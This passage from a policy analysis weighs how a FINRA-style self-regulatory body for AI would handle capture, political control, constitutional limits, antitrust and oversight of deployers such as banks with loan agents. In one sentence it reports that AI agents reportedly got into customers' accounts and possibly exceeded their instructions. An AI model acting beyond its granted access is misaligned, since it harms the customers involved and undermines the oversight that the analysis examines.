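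As Stigler argued, regulation can also serve an industry by keeping new competitors out. Steele warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst whom Kahn quotes, called the Hassabis plan a "self-serving roadmap".

Thomas thinks this danger is smaller in AI than among brokerages, because anyone who can spend billions training a frontier model can afford to comply with the rules. New entrants could also object during public comment, before a rule took effect. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities.

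These replies work for model developers, but they don't help small agent providers. A provider of loan agents may have ten employees and an open-weight model downloaded for free. Under Thomas's July design, it would have to use a model from the register and take responsibility for any retraining. The added cost of a compulsory audit could put it out of business.

Banks may already have some power to keep such providers out. In October, Axios reported that major US banks were restricting outside AI agents after reports that agents had got into customers' accounts and possibly exceeded their instructions (Alexis, 2026, *AI regulation push gains steam ahead of midterms*). The banks had a serious reason to act, but restricting outside agents also protects a bank's own loan agent from competitors that might recommend a cheaper lender.

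### Whether politicians would control the supervisor

A strong agency is the usual remedy for capture, but it could use its power for political ends. It might threaten a developer whose chief executive had criticised the president, or treat the president's friends leniently. The government's interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI in June showed how quickly officials could restrict a model without a settled procedure.

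Agencies such as the SEC once had some protection because the president could not dismiss their leaders at will. Thomas treats that protection as gone since the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, which concerned the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member. The proposed design therefore makes the SRO's board independent instead. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The agency could edit rules only on subjects listed in the statute and would have to give its reasons. Courts could review disputes.

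Nguyen and colleagues extend this concern to national security. An evaluator that finds a dangerous capability in a model may produce information that the government wants to classify. If officials classified too much, the evaluator could become an arm of the intelligence services. If the evaluator avoided sensitive subjects, it might leave dangerous capabilities unexamined. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the body decide from the start which results are public, which go only to the developer and which are secret.

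### Why private rules need public approval

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress generally can't give a private body unsupervised coercive power over others. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that courts have allowed private bodies to help with regulation if public officials keep the final authority. The doctrine applies to power that comes from a statute. A card network that drops an agent relies on its contracts instead, so it is more likely to face a dispute over those contracts or over competition law.

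The main recent case on FINRA is Alpine Securities v. FINRA. FINRA tried to use a fast procedure to expel Alpine, a brokerage, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC considered the merits. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that this was probably unlawful, because expulsion could put Alpine out of business before any public official had reviewed the decision. The ruling was preliminary and narrow, and it let FINRA continue the case as long as it did not expel Alpine before SEC review.

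The same reasoning could limit an SRO that wanted to stop a faulty loan agent. A large bank would survive a month without the agent, so a court might accept a temporary order from the SRO. But for a provider whose only product was the agent, the same order could be as final as expulsion was for Alpine. A statute could deal with this by requiring the agency to confirm or cancel any stop order within, say, three days.

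Lawsuits over horse racing have challenged a private body's power to make rules as well as its power to punish. In 2020 Congress gave the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body supervised by the FTC, power over safety and doping rules. A federal appeals court struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules for policy reasons. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the new rule-making process but objected that the authority still enforced the rules itself, while another appeals court rejected a similar challenge. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside both 2024 decisions and sent the cases back.

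Designers of an AI SRO would be wise to give the supervising agency full power over both rules and enforcement. Thomas's July design mostly does this. It also largely gives the agency the power to order suspensions, which the SRO would have had under the April plan.

The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a free-market legal group, thinks that no amount of supervision would make such a body constitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires officials with real executive power to take office through a process that involves Congress, such as Senate confirmation. WLF argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its examiners and rule-writers enforce federal law without any such appointment, and that an AI version would be too. It made the argument about FINRA in a July brief in another case, Kielczewski v. SEC.

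This is an advocate's position. Ramzanali and Lenhart read the courts as tying FINRA's legitimacy to SEC supervision, which suggests that supervision can be enough. If WLF prevailed, Congress could have public officials appoint the AI body's board, as the SEC appoints the board that oversees company auditors. But the president might then be able to control the board through those officials, and Thomas's design depends on the board being independent of the president.

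### Whether FINRA can be copied

The Cato Institute (2026) argued in August that Congress cannot simply copy FINRA. In the 1930s the SEC was supposed to stay in the background, and its chairman, William O. Douglas, described the government as keeping a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after failures by the private bodies, and the SEC now approves or reviews much of what those bodies do. Each addition to the SEC's powers made the system more accountable but also brought back some of the delay that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

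Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, made a related argument in a paper that month. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he sees a serious case for delegating power to private experts, because the government has less expertise than the developers, moves slowly and may be less acceptable to other countries as an evaluator. But he argues that advocates of delegation may overlook how often audited self-regulation has failed and the constitutional barriers it faces. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) would limit new oversight to clear market failures that hold back AI research and adoption, or to cases where uncertainty about the rules blocks important development.

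Cato's remedy is to divide the work between private bodies and federal agencies. Private bodies would develop tests and carry out audits, perhaps in competition with one another. An agency would decide whether to compel evidence, impose fines or block a model, or would promptly review such decisions before they took effect. Several specialised bodies would each answer to the agency with expertise in their subject. A body for biological risks, for example, might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set a common minimum, so that developers could not gain much by looking for the most lenient body.

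This would probably be easier to defend in court, and routine tests could change quickly because they would carry no penalty by themselves. It would depend on agencies having enough staff to review urgent cases promptly. The Cato Institute would therefore have the statute set deadlines for these reviews and specify whether a model may stay in use during an appeal.

### Agreements between competitors

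Competition law is a separate obstacle, since an SRO is a group of rivals agreeing on how to do business. Thomas notes that FINRA can coordinate competing brokerages without antitrust liability because Congress put the arrangement into law. No such law covers AI developers. Hassabis would let the new body coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the risks became serious enough. Without an antitrust exemption, that would look a lot like a cartel agreeing to limit output, even if the participants only wanted more time for safety work.

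Banks would face a similar problem if, say, 50 of them agreed through an SRO to admit only agents it had certified. A provider without a certificate could claim that its competitors had organised a boycott. The banks would have a better defence if a public agency had approved the standard and the provider could appeal to that agency.

Thomas suggests temporarily using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and shield them from antitrust claims. Developers could start writing test guidelines while Congress worked on a statute, and the government could buy AI only from companies that followed the approved guidelines. But the act is about national defence, so it would be a strange basis for rules on household loans.

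An exemption also removes a protection for customers. If banks could lawfully agree on which tests an agent must pass, they might also agree on a fee for access to accounts and call it a safety charge. The exemption would have to cover only standards the agency had reviewed.

### From a dozen developers to thousands of deployers

Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members. FINRA has more than 3,000, and its members are only one of many kinds of firm that could deploy agents. The bank in the loan example would be a member under the detailed plans only if it trained a frontier model itself.

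Google explicitly makes this division. It wants the new body to handle frontier risks such as cyberattacks, and existing law to cover widely used AI applications. It argues that an act that is illegal without AI is also illegal with AI. That is true of misleading a borrower, but a law against doing so doesn't necessarily require the bank to keep the agent's instructions, record which model was running, or retest the agent after an update. Without those records, it may be impossible to prove what went wrong.

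The line between the two categories also favours Google, which sells AI products in both. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

Thomas's July design would apply directly to a few deployers. If the bank built its agent on an open-weight model, it would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. The bank could truthfully attest to this and still instruct the agent to rank loans by monthly payment alone.

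### One AI body or duties for existing ones

Congress could extend a single AI body to cover deployers, or it could give the bodies and agencies that already oversee each industry new duties covering AI agents. Possible faults in the household's loan illustrate what each approach could do.

| Fault | SRO for model developers | Body or agency for the lender's industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model update makes loan comparisons worse | Can question the developer, but plans to test for other dangers | Can find the worse advice in the bank's logs, but can't question the developer |
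| The instructions rank loans by monthly payment | No authority over the bank | Can make the bank change the instructions |
| The bank sets no ceiling on payments | No authority over the bank | Can require a ceiling |
| One of the household's debts is missing from the data | No authority over the intermediary | Depends on whether it also oversees the intermediary |

A single body for all deployers could in theory deal with every row, but it would need to understand loans, insurance, medicine and shopping, among other things. It would also be enormous. If 5,000 firms each had one agent, and each agent's annual audit cost $300,000, the total would be $1.5 billion a year, more than FINRA's whole budget, which Thomas puts at $1.3 billion. The audits might well cost less, but many firms would have more than one agent.

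An existing sector body can recognize a bad loan and has some power over the lender. FINRA could add a rule for brokerages on agents' logs, with the SEC's approval. US banks have no equivalent of FINRA, so their government supervisors would have to impose the duty themselves or find a private body to run the tests. In India, Sahamati could add agents to its data-sharing code, but it would still not see the payment.

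Sector bodies also leave gaps. A retailer whose shopping agent offered to refinance a household's debts might not belong to any financial body. In other cases, two sector bodies might each assume that the other was responsible. Cato's common minimum would help, provided it covered what an agent does as well as how capable its model is.

The two approaches work better together, because the bank's overseer needs information that only the model's developer has. An SRO for developers could require its members to announce material updates in advance, keep old versions available for re-testing and answer questions from sector bodies. None of the 2026 plans fully includes these requirements. Meeting them would cost a developer far less than a separate audit by every industry that uses its model, and the bank would no longer depend on whatever terms it could negotiate.

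The shared testing equipment that Nguyen and colleagues propose could also serve sector bodies. A bankers' body could run its own loan cases on it, and the developers' SRO could use it to look for deception.

### Industry standards under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act separates writing technical standards from enforcing them. Thomas points out that the private bodies that write the standards consist mostly of industry participants. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is generally presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Public authorities, not the standards bodies, impose penalties, and for many breaches they can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

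Under this arrangement, an industry body cannot go easy on a member it has caught, because it does not bring cases, but it can still draft lenient standards. Suppose the act covered the household's loan agent, and a recognised standard let the agent rank loans by monthly payment alone. An authority would find it hard to punish a bank that had followed the standard, even though the household paid 790 more. The European Commission can refuse to recognise a weak standard, but its staff would first have to notice the problem in the draft.
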